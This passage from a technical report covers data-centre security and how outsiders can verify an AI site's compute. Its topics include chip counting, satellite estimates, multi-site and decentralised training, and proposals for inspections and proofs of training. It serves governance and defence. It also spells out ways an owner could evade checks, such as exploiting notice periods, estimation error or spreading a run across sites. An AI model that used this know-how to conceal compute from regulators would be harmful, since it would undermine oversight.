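Guo and Tomlinson discuss threats from suppliers and insiders, but their draft covers only the computing environment. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, which NIST is addressing separately. Several of these subjects were on the agenda of NIST's July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*. A site could follow every recommendation in the draft and still have an unguarded entrance, so an assessor needs other standards for the areas it excludes.

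**Power and cooling controls.** WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw away stock. Without coolant, chips overheat before staff can respond, so the control network should have no path to the internet or to ordinary servers. The assessor should also confirm that protection built into the equipment still works when the central controls send a wrong command.

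**Supply chain.** The SL5 draft calls for a list of suppliers ranked by how much damage each could do, security terms that also bind subcontractors, and checks for counterfeit parts. Buyers have limited influence over suppliers because few companies make the main components. Software supply chains can also be attacked. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that planted a malicious component in PyTorch, a widely used program for training models. The assessor should choose several installed programs and trace each to a signed and approved source.

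**Insiders.** Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels. People at the highest level go through new checks every 13 months, and people at the lowest every 18. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft does not settle whether SL5 is achievable without government help. Entry logs are good evidence of whether the two-person rule works, especially if the assessor compares them with camera recordings for a few nights and weekends.

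### Two views of the gap

The Foundation for American Innovation and IAPS both conclude that existing standards do not fit AI data centres, but they look at different parts of the problem. The foundation examined where the assumptions behind common security standards fail in a training cluster. These standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves the site, but nearly all training traffic passes between chips and is too fast for the usual inspection equipment. The foundation recommends keeping an existing catalogue such as SP 800-53 and adding what is missing, as RAND's SL3 list and the SL5 draft both do.

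IAPS focuses on attacks by states and on what governments should do. It considers three dangers neglected: signals that escape from hardware, tampering before delivery, and the theft of weights. Its recommendations include funding research, sharing incident reports, and moving the supply of key components out of China. It also calls for a dedicated standard because none existed at the time. ETSI has since published its specification, but this covers the computing platform and not the whole site.

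The foundation's analysis is the more practical of the two for an assessor, but it assumes a site with one owner and one user. A developer that rents its cluster also has to account for the operator's staff and perhaps other customers.

### How strong the public evidence is

The theft of a leading model is a real risk. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. There is much less public evidence about spying or sabotage inside data centres. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, made alarming claims about data-centre security in 2025, but it redacted parts of its report, so outsiders can hardly check the claims.

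The lack of known cases is not very reassuring either. IAPS notes that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents and that OpenAI did not inform the authorities of a significant breach in 2023. The theft of a model harms national security and other firms as well as the company that owns it, so companies have reason to spend too little on protection. An assessor should ask the owner for its confidential incident records and not rely on news reports.

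Physical attacks are better documented. Drones directly hit two of the three Amazon data centres damaged in the Gulf in March 2026, according to WilmerHale. About a month later, Iran threatened a $30 billion Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security, but no strike followed. These attacks show that a data centre can become a military target, though three damaged sites in one conflict are too few to estimate the risk elsewhere.

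A developer cannot provide its own air defence or hide a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, but it can choose another country or keep a recent checkpoint far away. However, IAPS expects power shortages and slow permits to push many projects outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. If the reference cluster were in such a region, a weekly checkpoint on encrypted drives would limit the loss to a week of training, worth about $39 million at the earlier estimate of $5.5 million a day. The developer would still need another cluster to continue training.

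### What security costs

Some strict measures take less staff time than they seem to. If a quarter of the reference cluster's 48 failures a day each need an hour's work at the rack, the two-person rule requires 24 hours of staff time a day, which is small for a site of this size. Finding enough vetted people is harder, because technicians from the chip's maker need an escort throughout their visit.

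The restrictions on researchers can cost more. When training goes wrong, engineers normally change the code and try again within minutes. In a weight enclave, they have to wait until someone has tested and signed the change. Leaving the whole cluster idle for four hours costs about $900,000. The developer can reduce this cost by preparing signed diagnostic programs in advance and returning to the last approved version while reviewers examine the new one.

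Maintenance during the run also means choosing between risks. Suppose the maker announces a serious firmware flaw, and the fix takes an hour per server. Updating every server at once stops training for an hour, which costs about $230,000. Updating one replica at a time costs the same in total and lets the operator stop if the first one has problems, but it leaves the last servers vulnerable for more than eight days.

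Encryption and monitoring can slow training. Once its recovery time is fixed, the reference cluster would finish in 66 days, so a slowdown of more than about 6% would make it miss the 70-day deadline. If the trial run took place with these functions switched off, its results do not apply to the protected cluster. The test team should repeat the speed test with every security setting that the real run will use.

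Some security gaps need not delay the run. A developer that has chosen SL3 may accept a hall without shielding, because shielding matters mainly against states. It should not start the run if ordinary servers can reach the management network, if one person can export a checkpoint, or if a test program in the agents' environment can contact an unapproved address.

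## Checking the declared capacity of one site

Most of the tests so far need the owner's cooperation. A lender, a researcher or a government may have only the owner's statement, such as "100,000 chips, ready in March". The owner may overstate the number to impress investors or understate it to avoid a regulator's attention. An outsider has to find out how many chips there are, which model they are, whether they are in this building, and whether they can be running on time.

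### Permits, images and heat

Permits are often the earliest evidence. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. According to Epoch AI, the application may include the generators' capacity, blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Grid operators also announce some large new loads. Permits and announcements show what the owner plans to build, but those plans can change, as when construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site paused in January 2025.

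Satellite images show what is on the site. Free Sentinel-2 images have low resolution, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Commercial images at 30 centimetres or less per pixel show individual fans on cooling units. If one hall of the reference site still had no roof in January, an outsider would have good reason to doubt that it could be ready in March. A finished roof is weaker evidence for the owner's claim, because the hall may be empty.

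Thermal images from drones can help show when a site starts operating. They cannot show what produces the heat, and the load banks used in commissioning give off as much heat as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, treats satellite and aerial images as less precise than an inspection. But such images allow continuous monitoring without entering the site, and they can reveal large differences between declared and actual infrastructure.

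### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for because large chillers are hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out. The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit. The computing power follows from this:

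computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the units also remove. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the power of the whole site. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, while the water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

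Agreement is not always this close. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was 77% to 118% of that figure. However, the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data, so the comparison is not an independent test. Their general margin of error, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, is a safer guide. If they estimated 200 MW of computing power for the reference site, the true value could easily be anywhere from 143 to 280 MW, so an owner who overstated capacity by 20% would probably escape notice.

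The largest errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1,500 MW for Fairwater, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, other researchers may find this step hard to repeat because Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

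Comparing several kinds of evidence reduces the risk. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Epoch AI used six sources, including company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they don't all depend on the owner.

### Converting power into chips

An outsider who knows a site's power can estimate its number of chips:

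chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

The table applies the formula to a site that draws 240 MW, as the reference cluster does at full load. As before, the power per chip includes what the equipment around it draws.

| What the outsider knows | PUE | Power per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power only | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 2.2 kW | 78,000 to 156,000 |
| Cooling design as well | 1.2 | 1.4 to 2.2 kW | 91,000 to 143,000 |
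| Chip model as well | 1.1 to 1.4 | 2.0 kW | 86,000 to 109,000 |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.0 kW | 100,000 |

Knowing the chip model narrows the range more than knowing the cooling design, because power per chip varies more than PUE. The figure in the last row is exact only if the PUE and the power per chip are exact. If each could be 5% too high or too low, the site could hold between 91,000 and 111,000 chips. The PUE range may also be too narrow. Epoch AI estimates that total power is 20% to 50% above computing power across the 96 sites in its database. At the top of that range, a PUE of 1.5, the smallest figure in the table would fall to about 73,000 chips.

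When nobody has disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from the owner's known purchases and the site's opening date, assuming chips enter service three months after they are sold. It then adds the power of the surrounding equipment. For servers from makers other than NVIDIA, it multiplies the power of the chip alone by 1.74. Applying that factor to the reference cluster's 1.4 kW chips would give 2.4 kW per chip and only 82,000 chips. For NVIDIA chips, Epoch AI calculates the server's share from data sheets instead.

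A meter reading can also understate a site's capacity, because a site rarely draws all the power it can. During training, the reference cluster's computing load averages 180 MW, so the whole site draws 216 MW. An outsider who took 216 MW for the site's full capacity would calculate that it holds 90,000 chips.

The units in the owner's claim need checking too. NVIDIA's GB200 contains two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. Epoch AI finds it usually means 50,000 chips. Some figures are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. The reference cluster's 100,000 chips would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

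Newer chips can raise a site's computing capacity much faster than its power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. The site would then have about 4.5 times the computing capacity with 1.7 times the power.

### Why power does not reveal the use

An outsider cannot tell from a site's power draw whether its chips are training a model or serving users, since either can keep them busy around the clock. Power draw may not even show that the site is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that some American cryptocurrency mines have capacities of up to 500 MW, and that smelters and chip factories also draw a steady load.

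A meter that takes at least two readings per second might detect the regular rise and fall in power draw during synchronous training. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with 1% false alarms. However, other loads with a similar rhythm can also trigger it, and nobody has yet tested it on a real large site.

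### Purchase and customs records

Invoices can give the chip model, quantity and serial numbers, which removes much of the uncertainty in the conversion. Customs records can confirm that a shipment entered the country. Neither shows which building the chips went to. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but a large company can divide its chips among many sites.

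A lender can also check whether the spending matches the declared capacity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, the reference cluster's 200 MW of computing equipment should have cost about $5.2 billion. If the accounts show only $3 billion, the owner may have received a large discount, or many of the chips may not have arrived. Delivery records from the supplier are better evidence than copies from the owner, who could have altered them.

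### Counting chips on site

The reference cluster has about 1,400 racks. If a team needs five minutes to count the servers in a rack and scan their labels, six teams can cover the whole site in about 20 hours. Opening all 25,000 servers would take much longer, so inspectors open a random sample and compare the chips inside with the delivery papers. As in the security tests, if 1% of the servers are empty or wrongly equipped, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance, inspectors need a sample of about 60 if the share is 5%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

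The inspectors should choose the sample of servers themselves. They can find missing servers by picking serial numbers from the owner's list and looking for them in the halls. They can find undeclared servers by picking servers in the halls and looking for them on the list. Neither method finds chips in a hidden room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, where inspectors visit during construction and compare the building with its drawings.

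An owner could copy labels, so inspectors can also use attestation. If inspectors send the chips a new random number and get it back signed with 100,000 different keys, that is good evidence that 100,000 chips exist, though some of them could be in another building. This evidence is only as strong as the chips' security, and Baker and colleagues cite cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the hardware security of leading companies.

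The notice period determines how much an owner can change before the visit. Suppose a crew can install 20 racks a day. With a month's notice, it could bring in 600 racks, or about 43,000 chips. With two days' notice, it could bring in about 2,900 chips. An unannounced visit is harder to prepare for, but it may disrupt training, and there may be no staff free to escort the inspectors. The parties could agree on a window of several weeks and let the inspectors choose a day within it, with 48 hours' notice. The owner could still remove chips after the visit, so Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident cameras.

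Inspectors need to see the hardware, but not the model, the training code or customers' data. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout. At a data centre, the owner's staff could accompany the inspectors and open the servers for them, and the inspectors could use a camera that stays on site until both sides have reviewed the pictures.

A correct chip count can still mislead if it does not specify the chips' condition. The table covers the earlier case in which a late transformer limits the reference site to 150 MW, with an assumed 3% of the powered chips failing their tests.

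| Count | Meaning | Best evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | The chips are in their racks | Inspection and serial numbers | 100,000 |
| Powered | The site can supply and cool them all at full load | An independent meter during a full-load test | 62,500 |
| Usable | They pass their tests and can work together on one job | Trial run | about 60,600 |

A lender that accepts the chips as collateral may care most about the first number. But the owner's claim would be wrong by almost 40% for a developer that wants to start training in March.

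### What two studies consider workable

Two studies from July 2025 examine how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Both deal mainly with how to verify what chips compute without exposing secrets, which is harder than counting the chips.

Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of chips for months, and assume that a state may be determined to hide violations. They describe six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three could start soonest, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. States could probably get around the technical methods until researchers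 make substantial progress.

The study treats satellite images, financial audits and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements, partly because a state could hide a data centre underground or under water. Such concealment matters less for a declared site, where inspectors already know which building to visit.

The other study comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make four pessimistic assumptions:

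- Training spread over many data centres loses little efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Agreements may have to cover even that work.

Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so within a few years if they tried seriously. One scheme for doing this would need special verification hardware in data centres and a neutral data centre that all parties had checked. Counting the chips at one large declared site needs neither. But they point out that proving something exists is much easier than proving it does not. An owner can show inspectors 100,000 chips more easily than it can prove that it has no others.

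### Objections over secrecy and access

Inspections can reveal more than the parties intended. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would learn how his security apparatus worked. Militaries may also refuse to disclose where their chips are, since an enemy could attack those locations. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk.

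The objection about location is weak for a site of 240 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten consider data centres above about 10 MW mostly detectable by satellite unless someone deliberately hides them, so declaring the location of a much larger site reveals little. The activity inside is more sensitive, particularly if military equipment shares the building. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from such equipment so that later inspections cause fewer security concerns.

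Access may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise first. A lender can make inspection a condition of the loan, and a government can require it by law within its own territory. An independent researcher usually has no such power and must rely on evidence from outside the site, which may leave an estimate of the chip count as wide as 78,000 to 156,000.

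## Verifying compute spread over several sites

Inspectors cannot determine the size of a training run by counting every chip at one site, because the run may also use other sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of spreading a run. In multi-site training, which they call distributed, one operator coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware over the internet and no central body is in charge. Both use similar methods to reduce traffic between sites, but only multi-site training has a single operator whom an assessor can question. Epoch AI calls both "decentralized", so readers have to check which kind an estimate covers.

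### Why operators spread a run

Developers spread training runs over several sites mainly to get enough power. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) looked for American gas power stations with spare capacity, and the largest had about 800 MW. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so several small connections may be ready before one large one. Utilities also prefer smaller contracts, because they can replace a small customer more easily if it goes bankrupt.

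Smaller sites fit on more plots of land, and an operator that runs out of room at one site can link another. Spreading a run over several sites can also keep a fire or grid fault at one from stopping the others.

Spreading a training run over several sites also has drawbacks. Long links can fail, every site needs its own permits and skilled staff, and future training methods may need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to spread their clusters above 10 gigawatts. Kryś and colleagues say that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were already trained in more than one data centre, though neither developer has published the distances between its sites.

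### What the link has to carry

Suppose the reference cluster's 100,000 chips are split between two sites of 50,000 each. Every replica stays within one site, so only the gradients have to travel between sites, and each site sends 4 TB to the other per step.

At the planned six seconds per step, this takes 5.3 terabits per second (Tb/s). The developer can more than halve the rate by processing 108 million tokens per step instead of 50 million, which lengthens each step to 13 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that larger steps stop helping beyond 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, and assumes that this limit grows with the square root of the amount of text. On that assumption, the limit for the reference run is about 160 million tokens, so 108 million is acceptable.

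| How often the sites exchange | Data each way | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6-second step | 4 TB | 5.3 Tb/s |
| Every 13-second step | 4 TB | 2.5 Tb/s |
| Once in 50 steps of 13 seconds | 4 TB | 49 Gb/s |
| Once in 50 steps, with 4-bit numbers | 1 TB | 12 Gb/s |

These rates are enough only if the exchange overlaps completely with the arithmetic. If training has to pause for the exchange, and the pause can take up only 5% of a 13-second step, the link must carry 49 Tb/s. A single pair of optical fibres can carry that if it has 64 channels of 800 Gb/s each, as Epoch AI assumes. Distance matters less than bandwidth. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so 1,000 kilometres add only 5 milliseconds each way.

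A company with its own fibre can synchronise two distant sites at every training step. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA tested this in May 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model and two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for a while before the sites compare results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

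1. All sites start with the same parameters, and each trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, such as 50.
2. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
4. They apply the average, together with some momentum from earlier rounds, and continue from the new parameters.

For example, a parameter that started at 1.00 might be 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other after 50 steps. The average change is −0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. Momentum moves the value further in the direction of earlier rounds' changes, which produces much better models than plain averaging. However, the method lets the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute.

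Synchronizing only every 50 steps reduces the average traffic but not the peak. Over a 50 Gb/s link, sending 4 TB at once would take almost 11 minutes, as long as the 50 steps take. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn. With 50 fragments of 80 GB, it sends one at each step. Each takes just under 13 seconds to send, and training continues meanwhile.

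The sites can also round the changes to fewer bits. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit numbers raised the error on unseen data by only 0.09% compared with 16-bit ones, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%.

The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets sites train without waiting for each other. It divides the chips into groups called learners. A central program collects fragments from the learners that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. If one learner fails, the others continue. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight learners achieved a goodput of 88%, against 58% for conventional training that can drop failed groups of chips. The simulation assumed one failure per chip per year, which is three to nine times the rate in the real clusters on which the trial-run thresholds were based, so a real site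 would probably gain less.

Google has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. A more useful comparison is with the same method inside one data centre, which was about as fast as the spread-out run.

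The evidence on lost learning is mixed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing compute by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites has an equal effect, training at two sites would take about 14% longer, and the reference run would take 73 days instead of 64. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no consistent loss with eight learners, and their method improved relative to conventional training as the amount of text grew. But the largest model in that comparison had 9 billion parameters, less than 1/200 of the reference model's count. A developer should plan for some loss until someone publishes a test at a larger scale.

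### Decentralised runs so far

Volunteers and small companies have much less bandwidth. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, at which sending the reference model's gradients once would take six days. Supporters of decentralised training accept such difficulties because they want models that no large company owns. Kryś and colleagues add that people might let a model learn from private data if the data never left their own machines.

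In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest such run to date. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. The software then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes and kept the rest for later rounds. Each change took 14 bits, including its position, instead of 32. Sending fewer changes and using fewer bits for each cut the traffic per exchange by a factor of 146.

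The table gives the compute of four public runs, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Participants | Parameters and tokens | Compute | Size of the reference run by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Open to anyone | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times |
| Consilience | Approved | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved, up to 112 chips | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,000 times |
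| Pluralis-8B | Open, 330 contributors | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times |

Pluralis-8B, the model in *Agora*, was trained for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards, and its error stayed close to that of a reference run at a single site. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but it was weaker on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in data and training method. The comparison shows that the method works, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the frontier.

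### How far both forms can grow

Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the reference run. It would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about five seconds. With links of 6,000 Tb/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the sites could exchange gradients in 0.22 seconds. Even if the exchange did not overlap with computation, it would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

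The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the data centres. This is a calculation that assumes each site already works well internally, and nobody has built such a network. But the margins are wide, so neither bandwidth nor cost seems likely to stop a large company from spreading a run over several sites.

The limit on decentralised training is the number of chips people will contribute. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what the reference cluster delivers at its planned MFU and goodput, so the reference run would take that network nearly 18 years.

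The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will continue. It uses two precedents to estimate how much hardware people might pool. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

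Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, and that fast growth could continue for three to six more years. These figures are not quite consistent, because at 20-fold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Growth would have to slow earlier than Epoch AI suggests, which strengthens its conclusion that decentralised runs will not reach the frontier this decade.

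### What the assessor of a multi-site run has to add

The assessor first runs the same tests at each site as for a single-site cluster. The assessor then tests the link between sites for at least a day at the full planned rate, in both directions at once, and records the slowest exchanges as well as the average. The link should have two cables on separate routes, since one excavator can cut both if they share a trench. Technicians disconnect one cable during the test and check that training continues on the other.

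The team should next test the loss of a whole site by shutting one site out of the trial run and bringing it back. If the reference run loses one of its two sites, it continues at half speed, provided the software can drop the missing replicas. The accepted schedule of 66 days leaves four days before the deadline, so the run can go without one site for about eight days and still finish on time. The returning site needs a current copy of the 28 TB training state, which takes 90 seconds to transfer at 2.5 Tb/s but 75 minutes at 50 Gb/s.

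Sites that open at different times often have different chips. If one of two equally large sites is 20% slower and both receive the same amount of data, the faster one waits at every step and the pair loses 11% of its combined speed. Giving the slower site 44% of the data avoids the wait.

Low-communication methods handle unequal speeds differently, but speed alone is a poor test of whether they work. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPUs, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and added further differences in speed. When every learner waited for the others, goodput was 84%. When the central program accepted whichever update came first, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short waiting period raised the score to 37.0 without lowering goodput. The assessor should therefore compare the trial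 run with a single-site run on loss and test results as well as step time.

Mixing chip types also makes silent data corruption harder to find, because technicians can compare results bit for bit only among chips of the same type.

The traffic between sites needs encryption because it can reveal the model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners send the parameters themselves, so someone who recorded every fragment once would have a complete copy of the model. The assessor checks where the operator keeps the keys and repeats the speed test with encryption on.

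Both sites hold the whole model, so a thief can choose the weaker one. The developer needs the same security level at every site and for the equipment that connects them. If one site meets SL3 and the other SL2, the run has only SL2 protection. SL5's limits on outgoing data remain unworkable even with low-communication training, because a single exchange of 4-bit changes would take six months at the rate in the earlier example.

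### Why counting by site does not limit a run

A lawful operator will give the assessor a list of its sites. A government that wants to know the size of a run may have no such list, which leads to an argument against relying on inspections:

1. Rules and inspections count compute site by site.
2. One run may use many sites.
3. Therefore, no single inspection sets an upper limit on the run.

In the two-site version of the reference run, each site contributes 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector who correctly measured only one site would account for half of the total compute.

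The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model's training compute, wherever the training takes place. Enforcement relies on developers' own reports, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Satellite images, power readings and chip counts could check those reports, but they all describe one site at a time.

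The second premise is strong for a few large sites. In Epoch AI's example, the extra cost is below 1% and the delay is 5% or less. The premise is much weaker for thousands of small sites, because the model learns less from the same compute as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute for the same result. At that ratio, the reference run, which costs about $350 million at $5.5 million a day, would cost about $2.1 billion.

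The best reason to think the problem is manageable is that few companies own enough data centres for a frontier run. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen do, even counting all their sites together. Their chip purchases are easy to follow, and each site is still too large to hide. Transformer adds that linking the sites requires conspicuous construction work. That last point is weaker now that Google has trained a model, though only a small one, across four regions over ordinary links.

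The conclusion is correct for a single inspection. Suppose, however, that a company owns three sites with 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips like those in the reference cluster. At the planned MFU and goodput, all 200,000 chips could perform at most about 10²⁷ FLOP in 64 days. Inspectors who had visited all three sites would know this limit, however the company divided its work. This result depends on the inspectors knowing about every site the company owns or rents.

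### Counting by owner and by run

A rule can therefore set two totals, one for all the compute a company controls and one for each training run. The company would declare which sites it has linked, how many chips each contributes, the capacity of the links, and the planned compute of the run. Inspectors could then check the declaration at each site. If the reference run is supposed to use 50,000 chips at each of two sites, the job records at both should show the same run on the same dates. The hours of all declared jobs should also add up to the hours the chips were working.

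A customer's total compute is hard to count when it rents from several cloud companies, because each company sees only its own part. Transformer suggests a government programme in which cloud companies share information about very large customers. Kryś and colleagues agree that this would help, but wrote in 2025 that work on checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads was progressing too slowly. Chip registries could supply some of the missing information.

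Employees can reveal what the records leave out. A large multi-site run needs staff at every site and a team that coordinates them, which means many employees know how the sites work together. Whistleblower protections make it safer for them to report a false declaration. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers whether developers could avoid regulation by spreading out their hardware, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

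Counting by owner does not work for decentralised training, where hundreds of owners may each contribute a little. At present this matters little for frontier models. The largest run in the table used about a twentieth of the European threshold, and it was public, with participants able to see each other's contributions. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no such project was yet fully decentralised, so a regulator could still approach its coordinating organisation. But a project the size of Folding@home would exceed the threshold, and Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits which models such rules can cover.

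Reinforcement learning could make both forms easier, because chips that only generate answers need little contact with each other. Training for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used answers generated on more than 800 participants' machines. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that researchers do not yet understand this kind of training well, so estimates based on pre-training may be too reassuring.

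### Proofs of training

Inspectors would need to rely less on declarations if a developer could prove mathematically what it had trained. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data in it. Baker and colleagues put the cost of applying this to training at about 500,000 times the original work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of that cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run:

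1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the initial parameters and the model's design.
2. During training, software publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while an independent device records fingerprints of the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats them and proves that the results match all the published fingerprints.

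This verification would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips calculate in exactly the same order each time, and the estimate for that part is based on tests with only eight chips. Overhead at the upper end of the range would make the reference run miss its deadline.

No working verification system exists. The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems and puts a first usable version about three years away. The proposal does not yet cover training across several data centres, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Even a complete version would prove only what happened in a declared run, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips.

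## Verifying compute that can be moved or rented out

An assessment describes a site as it was on the day of the visit. Afterwards, someone may move the chips or a whole modular data centre, or let a different customer use the hardware where it is.

| Change | How quickly it can happen | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips move | Days for a few racks, weeks for thousands of chips | Gaps in the halls, freight and customs papers, serial numbers |
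| A modular data centre moves | Days if the new site has power and cooling ready, otherwise months | Lorries and cranes, an empty plot, a new grid connection |
| The user changes | Minutes | Contracts, invoices and job records, but nothing visible from outside |

A crew that handles 20 racks a day, as in the earlier example, could remove 1,440 chips from the reference cluster in that time. An inspector in the hall would see the gaps, but an outsider probably wouldn't notice a small theft. One rack accounts for 0.07% of the site's computing power, far less than the error in any estimate from satellite images.

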